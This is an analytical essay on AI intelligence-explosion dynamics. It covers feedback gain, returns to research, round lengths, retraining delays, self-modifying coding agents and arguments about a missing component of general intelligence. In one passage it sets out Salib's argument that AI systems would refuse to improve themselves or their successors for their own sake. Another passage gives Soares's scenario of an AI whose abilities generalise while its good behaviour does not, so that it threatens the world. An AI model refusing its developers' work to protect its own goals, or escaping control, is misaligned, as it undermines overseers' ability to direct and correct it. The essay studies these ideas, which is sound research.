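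If the gain, k, is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", a view that Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson. The world economy has grown more or less exponentially for many decades, as if its gain were a little over 1. On this view, the move to silicon need not change that. AI takes over a growing share of the work, and growth speeds up gradually until the economy doubles every month to a year. Even at that extraordinary speed, no single AI would account for more than a tiny part of the growth.

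Yudkowsky favours a k far above 1, partly on evidence from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence does not seem to have required exponentially more natural selection. People have also gained from farming, science and computers without being able to use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make itself larger and faster.

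He says his summary of evolution is very much simplified. It does count against the fizzle, since brains improved without running into logarithmic returns. But it gives little evidence about the size of k, which depends on how much better a smarter designer is at making smarter designers. Natural selection did not become a better designer as the brains it shaped improved, so the fossil record contains no example of this self-improvement loop.

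In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that growth at a human pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow "keyhole" between petering out and exploding. A commenter pointed out that his example, dy/dt = my, has no keyhole, because it gives exponential growth for any positive m, however small or large. The commenter was right about the equation, but it applies only if returns stay constant as the system improves, which is the assumption critics doubt most.

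### Proportional gains and diminishing returns

The philosopher David Chalmers stated a version of this assumption in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that whenever a designer's intelligence rises, its skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. If each system designs one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), intelligence never reaches three times its starting level, however many generations follow.

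Chalmers argued briefly for the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their abilities differed fairly little, but Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Chalmers thought a 10 per cent increase in ability would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this example far too weak. It covers only the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. High returns at that point do not show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

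Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, only by increasing their research effort eighteenfold.

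Thorstad grants that AI systems doing research would cope better than people with the volume of existing knowledge. But he argues that they would still face depletion, because good ideas become harder to find however intelligent the researcher is. Yudkowsky had earlier given a partial answer, arguing that an intelligent agent looks for a way around whatever is holding it back, whereas uranium bricks do not push out a cadmium rod that somebody inserts. This helps if other approaches to better AI are less depleted, but not if every approach gets harder at a similar rate.

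A more direct reply to the objection about diminishing returns is that the number of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty of making further improvements. Chalmers's ladder has one designer in each generation, but better software would also allow more copies of the designer to run on the same computers.

### Harder problems against more researchers

A standard equation from the economics of growth captures this race between difficulty and labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes it from the economist Charles Jones and adapts it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Then

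dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant for the productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers working at once make only about 1.4 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage improvement that the same researchers can make in a year to about 71 per cent of what it was.

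Once AI does all the research, its labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C·A. Putting this into the equation and holding C fixed gives

dA/dt = c·A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β

When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. When p is greater than 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, taking 2^(1−p) times as long. For p = 1.2 that factor is about 0.87, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes ten and a half months and the tenth about three and a half. The ten doublings take 5.8 years and multiply efficiency a thousandfold. For p = 0.8 each doubling takes longer than the last, and the same gain takes about twenty years.

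So growth can accelerate even as ideas get steadily harder to find, provided that λ is larger than β. Researchers often express the same condition through the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If research input grows at a steady rate, r equals λ/β, so r is greater than 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

The values of p and r do not indicate the same speed. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, p is 1.2 and r is 1.5. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.1, p is still 1.2, but r is 3. A value of r a little above 1 implies only mild acceleration. If r is 1.2, p is at most about 1.17, and each doubling takes at least 89 per cent as long as the one before.

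The returns to research, r, play roughly the same role as k in the simple model, with improvement counted in doublings. When efficiency doubles, AI labour doubles too, and if r is above 1, the extra labour more than offsets the increased difficulty of the problems. The match is loose because a process with r below 1 slows down but never quite stops. Crossing the threshold need not make much visible difference at first. Two fields with r at 0.8 and 1.2 could each take a year to complete their first doubling and be only about ten months apart by the end of their third.

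### How large are the returns?

Thorstad's figures for computer chips allow a rough estimate of r in that field. Transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold, even though chips are a leading example of ideas getting harder to find. If chips had been doing the research, with labour in proportion to the number of transistors, progress in chips would have accelerated sharply.

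This weakens Thorstad's inference that growth slows as ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't establish that AI would take off. The estimate is for hardware, where each improvement has to be manufactured before it can contribute to the next, and the returns on software may be different. More transistors also wouldn't have meant proportionally more research labour. Thorstad points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

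He supports this point with work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In chess and Go this is partly because the rating scale is logarithmic. Yudkowsky offered another explanation in *Hard Takeoff*. The chess computer Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions, which brings logarithmic returns, while people who spend linearly more time studying chess seem to improve linearly because they learn its regularities. If Yudkowsky is right, the returns depend on the kind of algorithm, and figures from brute-force search would be a poor guide to an AI that understands what it is doing.

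The efficiency model avoids much of this dispute because it counts copies of a system rather than measuring how intelligent they are. The difficulty is then the value of λ. Yudkowsky maintained that a thousand scientists are a poor substitute for one who has read all their papers. If so, extra copies add little and λ is low, so his own argument counts against the easiest way for r to exceed 1, which is to run more copies.

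For AI software, both halves of the ratio are hard to measure. Researchers have to separate efficiency gains from the effect of bigger computers, and research input includes computing power for experiments as well as people's time. Small errors can change whether the estimate implies accelerating or slowing growth. If efficiency had doubled six times while research input doubled five times, r would be 1.2. If input had actually doubled seven times, r would be 0.86, which would imply slowing growth.

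Even an accurate figure would describe only the past. The growth equation assumes that λ and β stay constant, and Ord warns that without a strong assumption like this, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He would still count returns above 1 as limited evidence for one. He adds that these growth models behave completely differently near the borderline, while every measurement of AI capability is rough.

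Thorstad's example of what can go wrong is a well-known model from 1960, which fitted accelerating growth to the world's population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model had fitted the past well, but the conditions behind the growth changed.

Thorstad expects AI to face both physical limits and steps that are hard to speed up. Either would eventually stop the acceleration, but not necessarily before AI had gone far beyond human ability.

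### When AI overtakes human researchers

Bostrom defined a different turning point, the crossover, beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. In the simple model, AI's share of improvement equals k once improvement has settled, so AI overtakes people at k = 0.5. The process is still far from self-sustaining at that point, because improvement would halve with every round if people stopped working.

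The crossover can be gentle, as Bostrom's own example shows. He supposes that a system has been doubling in capability every 18 months under constant outside effort, which implies that improvement gets easier in proportion to the system's intelligence. Once the system also contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, the model gives a doubling in 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase in 17.9 months and infinite capability in 18 months. These figures fit a calculation that begins when the system and the outsiders contribute equally, at which point progress is only twice as fast as before. The explosion comes later, because he assumes that improvement keeps getting easier.

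Thorstad objects that the history of computing does not support this assumption, because effort on chips rose eighteenfold rather than staying constant, and intelligence did not keep pace with the hardware. He concludes that with these corrections the model would not produce even exponential growth. The rise in effort is not enough by itself to support that conclusion. Bostrom's assumptions amount in the long run to a p of 2, and an r of 5 with no duplicated effort still gives a p of about 1.8. The objection depends mostly on the claim that intelligence lags far behind computing power, and how far it lags is an open question.

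Christiano argued that AI overtakes human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are. Progress at any moment is the sum of what people and AI contribute. Say people contribute one unit a year and AI's contribution doubles annually from an eighth of a unit. The totals run 1.125, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 9. Growth speeds up noticeably around the point where AI's contribution matches people's, as Christiano told Yudkowsky it would, but there is no sudden jump from one year to the next. He thought one could then estimate the time to takeoff from how long AI takes to become twice as useful, which he expected to be about a year, not weeks.

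Christiano compared the alternative to predicting that human culture would change infinitely fast from the moment it appeared. He thought the more obvious prediction was that cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory that had been. He also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to tell when AI had caught up. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, which Yudkowsky thought would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

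The question about prehistory only slightly weakens Christiano's argument, because one quantity can catch up with another even if nobody can name the date. The doubt about measurement matters more, because a gradual crossover is less useful as a warning if people cannot see it. However, this doubt does not affect his argument about the shape of growth.

The argument also depends on AI's contribution passing through the middle of the range. In the simple model, a modification that took k from 0 to 3 in one step would skip the crossover. Improvement per round would go from h to 4h, then 13h, then 40h.

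### Is the threshold a last enabling change?

A threshold in the gain, k, is a good explanation for why the decisive change comes late, and it doesn't require anyone to have overlooked something. Many separate advances raise k, and one of them happens to be last. In Chicago, the final twelve inches of control rod withdrawn differed from the earlier inches only in their place in the sequence.

For the same reason, the change can't be identified from the threshold alone. A better training method, a larger computer or the automation of another research task could each raise the gain above 1. Researchers can at least try to estimate k or r as AI improves, and a figure well below 1 would count against the claim that a crossing is near.

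Crossing the threshold can have a large effect but does not guarantee one. A gain just over 1 gives slow growth for many rounds, and with p at 1.2, a thousandfold increase takes years if the first doubling takes one year. The change causes a sudden jump only if it raises the gain well above 1 or starts a much faster loop, as prompt neutrons would have done in the pile.

The threshold is weakest on the requirement that no partial version has nearly the same effect earlier. With a gain of 0.9, the process eventually runs at ten times human speed, and over the first hundred rounds a gain of 0.999 has nearly the same effect as one of 1.001. A defender could argue either that the gain rises too fast for improvement to settle at those levels, or that a single modification takes it from a low value to a high one, with little sign beforehand. But such a modification would not be ordinary, and the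 defender would have to explain how it multiplies the gain several times over in one step and why earlier versions barely raised it.

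## Shortening the time each round of improvement takes

A second candidate for the last enabling change is a shorter round of improvement, with the same feedback gain. Developers improve AI systems mainly by training successors, which takes months. If a system could alter itself in minutes, the same series of improvements would happen tens of thousands of times faster.

Suppose the gain is 1.001 and people no longer contribute anything. Improvement per round then doubles about every 693 rounds, which takes almost 58 years if a round lasts a month and under 12 hours if it lasts a minute. A higher gain alone does not make growth sudden. With a gain of 2, improvement per round doubles every round, but that would be only once a decade if every round needed a new way of making chips.

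*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round its generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions. According to Ord, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, while finding a better way to train models takes months. Designing a better scaffold, the program that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds.

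The comparison between months and minutes assumes that the gain stays the same when rounds get shorter. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives an example where shorter rounds would not help, in which a program that speeds up other programs is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes no further speedup is possible. These figures are illustrative, but they imply a gain of about 0.15, so the total improvement would never exceed about 24 per cent, even if each pass took a millionth of a second. The program finds the same kinds of improvements more quickly but doesn't become able to find new ones.

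### When growth could become infinite

Under the growth equation dA/dt = cA^p, A reaches infinity in finite time whenever p is above 1. Ord argues that this result depends on treating feedback as continuous, so that every gain contributes to the next one immediately. Real feedback loops take time. For example, the howl from a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

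His theorem puts the steps back in. Let T(n) be the time the nth round takes and ΔA(n) the improvement it brings. Capability grows without limit before some finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- the times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total;
- the improvements ΔA(1) + ΔA(2) + ΔA(3) + … do not.

If the times taken by successive rounds have no finite total, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, capability never passes a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite total but the improvements do not, infinitely many rounds fit in before a certain date, and capability passes every level by then.

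Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on units of time, and each multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast but does not become infinite in finite time, because the times have no finite total. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability does become infinite in this case, and if the first round takes a month, it does so within 101 months.

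But the theorem is a poor guide to whether a jump would be sudden. The second process would need more than five years and over 10^43 rounds to reach a hundred times the improvement of its first round. Now suppose every round takes a month and adds A² to capability A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then to over 3 million and, after six months, to over 10 trillion. Anyone would call this an explosion, even though the theorem shows that capability never becomes infinite. Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, the default once rounds have a real duration. He adds that speeding up ordinary progress tenfold could be dangerous even without changing the shape of its growth curve.

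The same example shows that the doubling time of capability can shrink without rounds getting shorter. Each round still takes a month, but it brings more doublings than the one before. Ord therefore wants generation times measured directly, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them.

### Solomonoff's four years

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple case in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If AI took over the research that keeps this going, each doubling would also make the AI researchers twice as fast. After a first doubling that took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and the tenth about a day and a half. The times 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to four years, when speed would become infinite.

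The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if speed does not double each round. According to Ord, it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation were only n times as fast, the total would grow without limit.

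Solomonoff's example leaves out a great deal. Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and money, and factories take time to build whoever designs the chips. These delays suggest a floor, a generation time that no amount of intelligence can reduce. In Solomonoff's example, a floor would have these effects:

| Shortest possible round | Time to a thousandfold increase in speed | Growth from then on |
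|---|---|---|
| None | Just under 4 years | Infinite at 4 years |
| 1 month | About 4.3 years | Doubles every month |
| 6 months | 7 years | Doubles every 6 months |

If each round must take some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, but a minimum of one month would delay the thousandfold increase by less than four months. Whether people would experience a leap depends on how long that minimum is, which Ord does not estimate. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit on capability.

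In that account, progress accelerates because generation times fall over many rounds. A sudden start would require a single change that caused most of that drop.

### How much retraining slows things down

Training time could limit how short each round of improvement can get. A discovery about how to build better models usually has no effect until somebody trains a model with it, and in early 2025 a leading model took about three months to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how this delay would affect the pace of progress once AI performs all AI research.

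It starts from a rough estimate that the efficiency of AI software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. For the overall pace to double, training must also take half as long. Developers can use one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of training a better one. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. This assumes that running more chips in parallel can shorten training. If it can't, retraining could slow the acceleration much more.

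Retraining causes a greater delay when acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If doubling the pace of progress took only one doubling of efficiency without retraining, it would take two with retraining.

A simple simulation in the same note gives a larger delay. In its main case, capability becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. If training initially takes 30 days instead of 100, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. These dates have the flaw that Ord points out, because growth in the simulation can reach infinity, but comparing them is still useful. The simulation also makes progress easier in one respect, by assuming that developers can keep adding to a single long training run and never have to start again.

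The two estimates differ mainly in when training gets shorter. The first assumes that AI speeds up research gradually and that developers cut training times along the way. The simulation assumes that full automation arrives while training still takes months. Forethought concludes that retraining matters more if the change is expected to be more sudden. This is a problem for those who expect a jump, because a developer taken by surprise would start with slow training.

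Eliminating the training run would not be enough either, because the rest of the time between models would also have to shrink. When the note was written, the gap between leading models was one to two years, and training took up only an eighth to a quarter of it, even if training and research never overlapped. However, neither estimate includes improvements that work without retraining, such as better tools or cheaper ways of running a model. According to the note, these could make a very fast takeoff possible.

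### A program that rewrites itself

In one early idea of self-improvement, an AI would avoid the delay of retraining by reading its own source code, finding the flaws and writing a better version. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea a precise form in 2003 with the Gödel machine, which rewrites part of its code only after proving that the change will help it reach its goals. Nobody has found a practical way to do this, because we can hardly ever prove that a change to a complex program will improve it.

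Yampolskiy knew of no working recursively self-improving software in 2015 and collected arguments that there never could be any. One is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem but rewrites itself into one that can. Then the rewriting was part of a way of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it after all. The argument is valid if a program's abilities include whatever it could eventually do by any route, including building a successor. By this definition, an AI that rewrote itself to reach an answer in an hour instead of a century would have gained nothing.

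His practical objections are more serious. A change that makes a system better at one thing often makes it worse at another, so a system would need a reliable test of its own general ability, including ability beyond anything yet seen. Individually harmless errors could also build up from one version to the next until they caused a failure. Both problems get worse as rounds get shorter, because careful testing takes time. A system that rewrites itself every minute must either test very little or find a way to test very quickly.

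Modern AI poses a further difficulty because most of a model's ability lies in billions of numerical weights that training sets and nobody can read like a program. The training code is fairly short and easy to edit, but editing it doesn't change an existing model. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the code around the model, and this takes effect at once but leaves the model unchanged. Changing the model itself generally requires more training. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on an existing model, is slower than rewriting the scaffold but faster than training a new model.

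The most interesting missing piece for a sudden jump is a way to make a model generally more capable within minutes by editing its weights directly. An AI might learn to predict the effects of such edits, much as AI learned to predict how proteins fold, but it would need many examples of edits and their results. Collecting them would require running and scoring models, which is also most of the work of training, so it is unclear how much time the method would save.

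### What fast loops have achieved

The best-known attempt to build a working system based on the Gödel machine replaces proof with testing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent, a program that used a language model to read, write and run code. Its only two tools ran commands and edited files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive and had it study records of its failures, propose a new feature and add it to its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it worked and could still edit code. Weaker agents stayed too, since one of them might lead to a better design later.

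Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, better handling of long texts and a procedure for reviewing their own solutions.

The experiment contains some real recursion. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, the system did worse than when improved agents modified themselves, so improvement helped to cause further improvement. But the language model and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing agents from it stayed fixed throughout. The researchers had also made the first agent deliberately simple, which left easy gains to find. And on Polyglot, one model rewrote the agents and a different one was tested, so a higher score there is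 only indirect evidence of greater skill at self-modification.

We can't tell from eighty rounds that end at 50 per cent whether the gain was close to 1. Ord expects loops of this type to level off quickly, because repeatedly redesigning the scaffold does not improve the model inside it.

Related systems have changed other parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the record of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search. This makes sense if the agents that program best don't always produce the best descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-agent, which builds itself new tools in the middle of a task, so its rounds are about as short as they can be. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, a 2024 system, can also modify the procedure they use to modify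 themselves. All of these systems rewrite the program around a model without changing its weights.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, came closer to having a model speed up its own development. It used the company's Gemini models to propose changes to programs, and automatic tests to score each proposal. One of its changes made a key operation in training Gemini 23 per cent faster and cut the total training time by 1 per cent. People still chose the problems and set the tests, and the models did not change during the search. A 1 per cent reduction shortens a three-month training run by less than a day, and halving the time would take 69 successive reductions of that size.

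Automated research loops go a step further by experimenting with training. Ord cites Autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an AI agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that help. This improves the small model but not the agent doing the research. To improve the agent, somebody would have to apply the discoveries to a model as large as the agent's own, which would take another full training run.

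In each of these cases, the quick part of the loop improves something other than the model doing the improving, as one would expect if shortening the rounds lowers the gain.

### Whether an AI would refuse

All of this assumes that a system able to improve itself would do so. The usual argument for that assumption is that greater ability helps with almost any goal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI threatens its less capable predecessor for the same reasons it threatens people. He uses words such as "fear" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

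His example is an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the old one's hardware for the metal. Giving the new system exactly the same goal may not prevent this. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two become rivals, and the newer one is stronger.

An AI's behaviour would then depend on which of three abilities it acquires first: improving itself, recognising the danger, or making sure its successor shares its goals. Salib thinks roughly human-level intelligence is more than enough to recognise the danger, but humans have not solved the problem of controlling a successor's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause near human level if the choice is left to AI systems. He considers whether competition could force them to continue anyway, as it seems to force AI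 companies, but thinks AI systems could cooperate more easily than people do.

Even if AI systems object to being improved, they may not be able to prevent it. Developers now decide when to train a successor, and they could replace a system that refused to help with one that would. Salib's argument is also weakest for small changes. A faster way of multiplying matrices gives an AI no new goals, so it would have little reason to object. It would have the most reason to resist quick and extensive edits to its own weights, which this candidate for the last enabling change requires.

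If Salib is right, his argument could also help explain a late jump. AI systems might be able to improve themselves for years but hold back until one of them learned to pass on its goals reliably. The last enabling change would then be a discovery about control. But this explanation works only if people had not used the systems' ability to self-improve in the meantime, and it is hard to see why they wouldn't.

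### How a faster loop fares on the four requirements

This candidate is a method that lets a system make itself generally more capable, including by changing its weights, within minutes or hours and without a long training run. Developers could at least check for it by measuring how long each round of improvement takes before and after.

The method might come late because it depends on a much better understanding of trained networks than anyone has now, or on quick, trustworthy tests of general ability.

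Shortening each round from a month to a minute makes rounds about 44,000 times faster. This could have an enormous effect, but only if the gain in the fast loop stays above 1 for many rounds. The self-applied program is an example of what happens when it doesn't, and the systems built so far provide little evidence that quick changes have a high gain.

The hardest requirement for shorter rounds to meet is that no partial version has a nearly equal effect earlier. Rounds could shrink from a month to a week, a day and an hour before they reached a minute. If the gain stayed the same, a system that improved itself once a day would already improve about thirty times faster than one that did so once a month, and people would notice long before rounds took a minute. Fine-tuning is already a halfway point between retraining a model and editing it directly, and a first crude method of direct editing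 would probably work on a few narrow skills before it worked on general ability. The best argument that shorter rounds could still meet the requirement is that quick changes might have a gain just below 1 until one improvement raised it well above 1. The jump would then depend on that improvement, and the short rounds would only determine how fast it happened.

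## Adding a missing component of general intelligence

Adding a missing component might give AI an ability it completely lacked, whereas a higher feedback gain or a shorter round of improvement would only make it advance faster. Today's systems could be good at thousands of separate tasks and still lack something they need to handle unfamiliar work without help. The last enabling change would then be whatever supplies that component, after which skills that had developed separately would start to work together.

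Recursive self-improvement has only a small role in this account, because the new component would raise capability by itself. Defenders of the account therefore don't have to explain how a minor change to a feedback loop could have an enormous effect, but they do have to say what the component is and how people have built so much useful AI without it.

### Reflection as the last gear

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a mind as many specialised processes that depend on one another, arranged on five levels: code, sensory modalities (systems for handling sight, sound and other senses), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A machine could have most of these levels and still be far from generally intelligent. For example, a machine with perception, memory and concepts could recognise a bridge, recall other bridges and sort them into types, but be unable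 to examine how it arrived at its own designs when they keep failing. Adding reflection, the ability to examine and redirect its own thinking, would let it correct the way it uses all its other skills. Reflection would come late because the other parts must exist before it can act on them.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky gave self-modelling an early role in his guess at how humans pulled away from other apes. He suggested that the need to model other apes led to better self-modelling, which supported recursion (nesting one thought inside another). Recursion, in his account, enabled language, which gave rise to politics and made it more valuable to outwit rivals. His point was that no single improvement put humans ahead. One led to another, each making the next more likely, in a cascade that never started in chimpanzees. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* guessed instead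 that the final part was language. The commenter argued that chimpanzees can form simple concepts, but that humans attach words to them and can then use circuits that evolved for concrete things to process abstract ideas.

A cascade could look sudden in the fossil record millions of years later, even though anyone living through it would see many stages, each a little more capable than the last. Christiano expects AI to improve in small steps like these.

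Reflection is also unlikely to be what AI lacks now. Language models routinely check and revise their reasoning as they work. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment added a procedure for reviewing their own solutions, but this was only one of several additions that improved their performance.

### Skills that suddenly carry over

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicted a sudden change, which he calls a "sharp left turn", without naming a particular missing component. He expects that some team will have an AI that works well so far outside its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and threaten the world more or less on its own. It would probably not need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without first being bred for rocket engineering. He adds that the system's abilities would carry over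 to new areas, but whatever had kept it well behaved would not.

Like his reply to Christiano, this prediction does not depend on recursive self-improvement, since humans far outdo every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains.

He expects the turn because he thinks good thinking is an "attractor well", like a valley that a ball will roll into from many starting points. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and he believes a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie many facts about sharing apples. He therefore expects a system that is trained far enough to arrive at good thinking.

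A parable from *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* helps explain why an AI might gain the missing component late. Some creatures evolve the ability to add 5 to a number because it solves one of their problems. Later they evolve the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover nearly every sum the creatures need, so general addition would give them no advantage. If one creature acquired general addition anyway, it would do about as well as before on familiar sums but could suddenly do all the others. Similarly, if an AI with thousands of trained skills learned to reason in general, it might improve little on familiar tests but a great deal on other tasks.

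Critics doubt that reasoning resembles addition in this way. One short rule covers every sum, but nobody has shown that one method covers physics, persuasion and running a company. Soares says that his mind could be changed by a technical understanding of intelligence, or by systems passing certain levels of capability without a sharp turn, though he can't say in advance which levels. He also concedes that most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared, so sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. He may be right, but this leaves very few ways to test his view.

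### An undiscovered learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives a much more concrete account in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a learning algorithm that the human brain uses and language models lack. He locates it mainly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He thinks the cortex starts out random and acquires nearly all its knowledge by learning. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of how it does this, but the theories contradict one another and have produced only toy simulations.

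The algorithm's main effect would be to let a machine work out things it doesn't know. A person given a new kind of remote-controlled robot will learn to operate it within hours, with no research project to adapt their brain to it. Byrnes thinks a future AI will do the same, whereas language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text. Imitation produces impressive abilities quickly, but it is unclear how it could take a model far beyond what people already know. He contrasts language models with deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a grammatical language without having one around them. A language model trained without any grammatical sentences would not start producing them.

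Byrnes expects the algorithm to come late mostly because it is hard to find. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize and the prospect of lasting fame, even though the proof might turn out to be short. Even an easy idea can take a long time to appear, as wheeled suitcases did. He concedes that such delays are rare where a technology could be extremely profitable. Language models may add to the delay, because a rival approach will attract little money or attention until it can do something language models can't.

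Once the approach does anything impressive, Byrnes expects the remaining work to take between zero and 30 person-years. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years, his upper estimate for the time from an apparently irrelevant technology to superintelligence. At the lower end, a single training run could get all the way there within a week. By his account, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development, estimates millions of person-years for the same gap. He also guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a system to human level. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that progress would be very fast even without extra effort.

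He believes this because a system that doesn't imitate has to build its understanding from nothing. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. He argues that anything that could stop a brain-like AI short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work.

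Byrnes uses the same reasoning against Christiano. Speed, size and copying could each compensate for some weakness in an early system, so one might expect a series of clumsy intermediate versions. Byrnes replies that progress would be smooth only if something let the new approach do impressive things while keeping it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what would do that.

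The history of language models counts against Byrnes's view. As a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out, a 30-page guide could explain most of how a modern language model works, yet getting from the basic idea to today's systems took many years of research. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answers that the gains in language-model algorithms depend on the models' need for enormous amounts of data and computing power, which a brain-like system would not share. The commenter also suggested that people could combine the new algorithm with language models, which would produce the intermediate systems that Byrnes thinks are missing.

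Failing to think of a bottleneck is also weak evidence that there isn't one, because nobody has built the system and researchers usually discover bottlenecks by building things. Human brains suggest at least two. A child with a healthy cortex still needs years of experience and teaching to become capable, as well as drives such as curiosity to direct learning. Byrnes expects engineers to cut the training to a couple of weeks early on. But they might take a long time to find the right drives or the right things to teach, and would have useful systems of limited ability in the meantime.

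### From chimpanzees to the Moon

All these accounts draw on human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, a short time for natural selection to redesign a brain, and Yudkowsky says the two species share 95 per cent of their DNA. Yet humans have achieved vastly more, including designing spacecraft, an ability natural selection never directly rewarded. On this argument, a modest change to a brain that had evolved for an ape's problems enabled it to solve problems of almost any kind. If so, AI development may include a similar step.

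"Modest" could mislead here, because the human and chimpanzee genomes differ at tens of millions of positions and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Byrnes also argues that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. That sets only a loose limit, since the genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, enough for a very complicated design.

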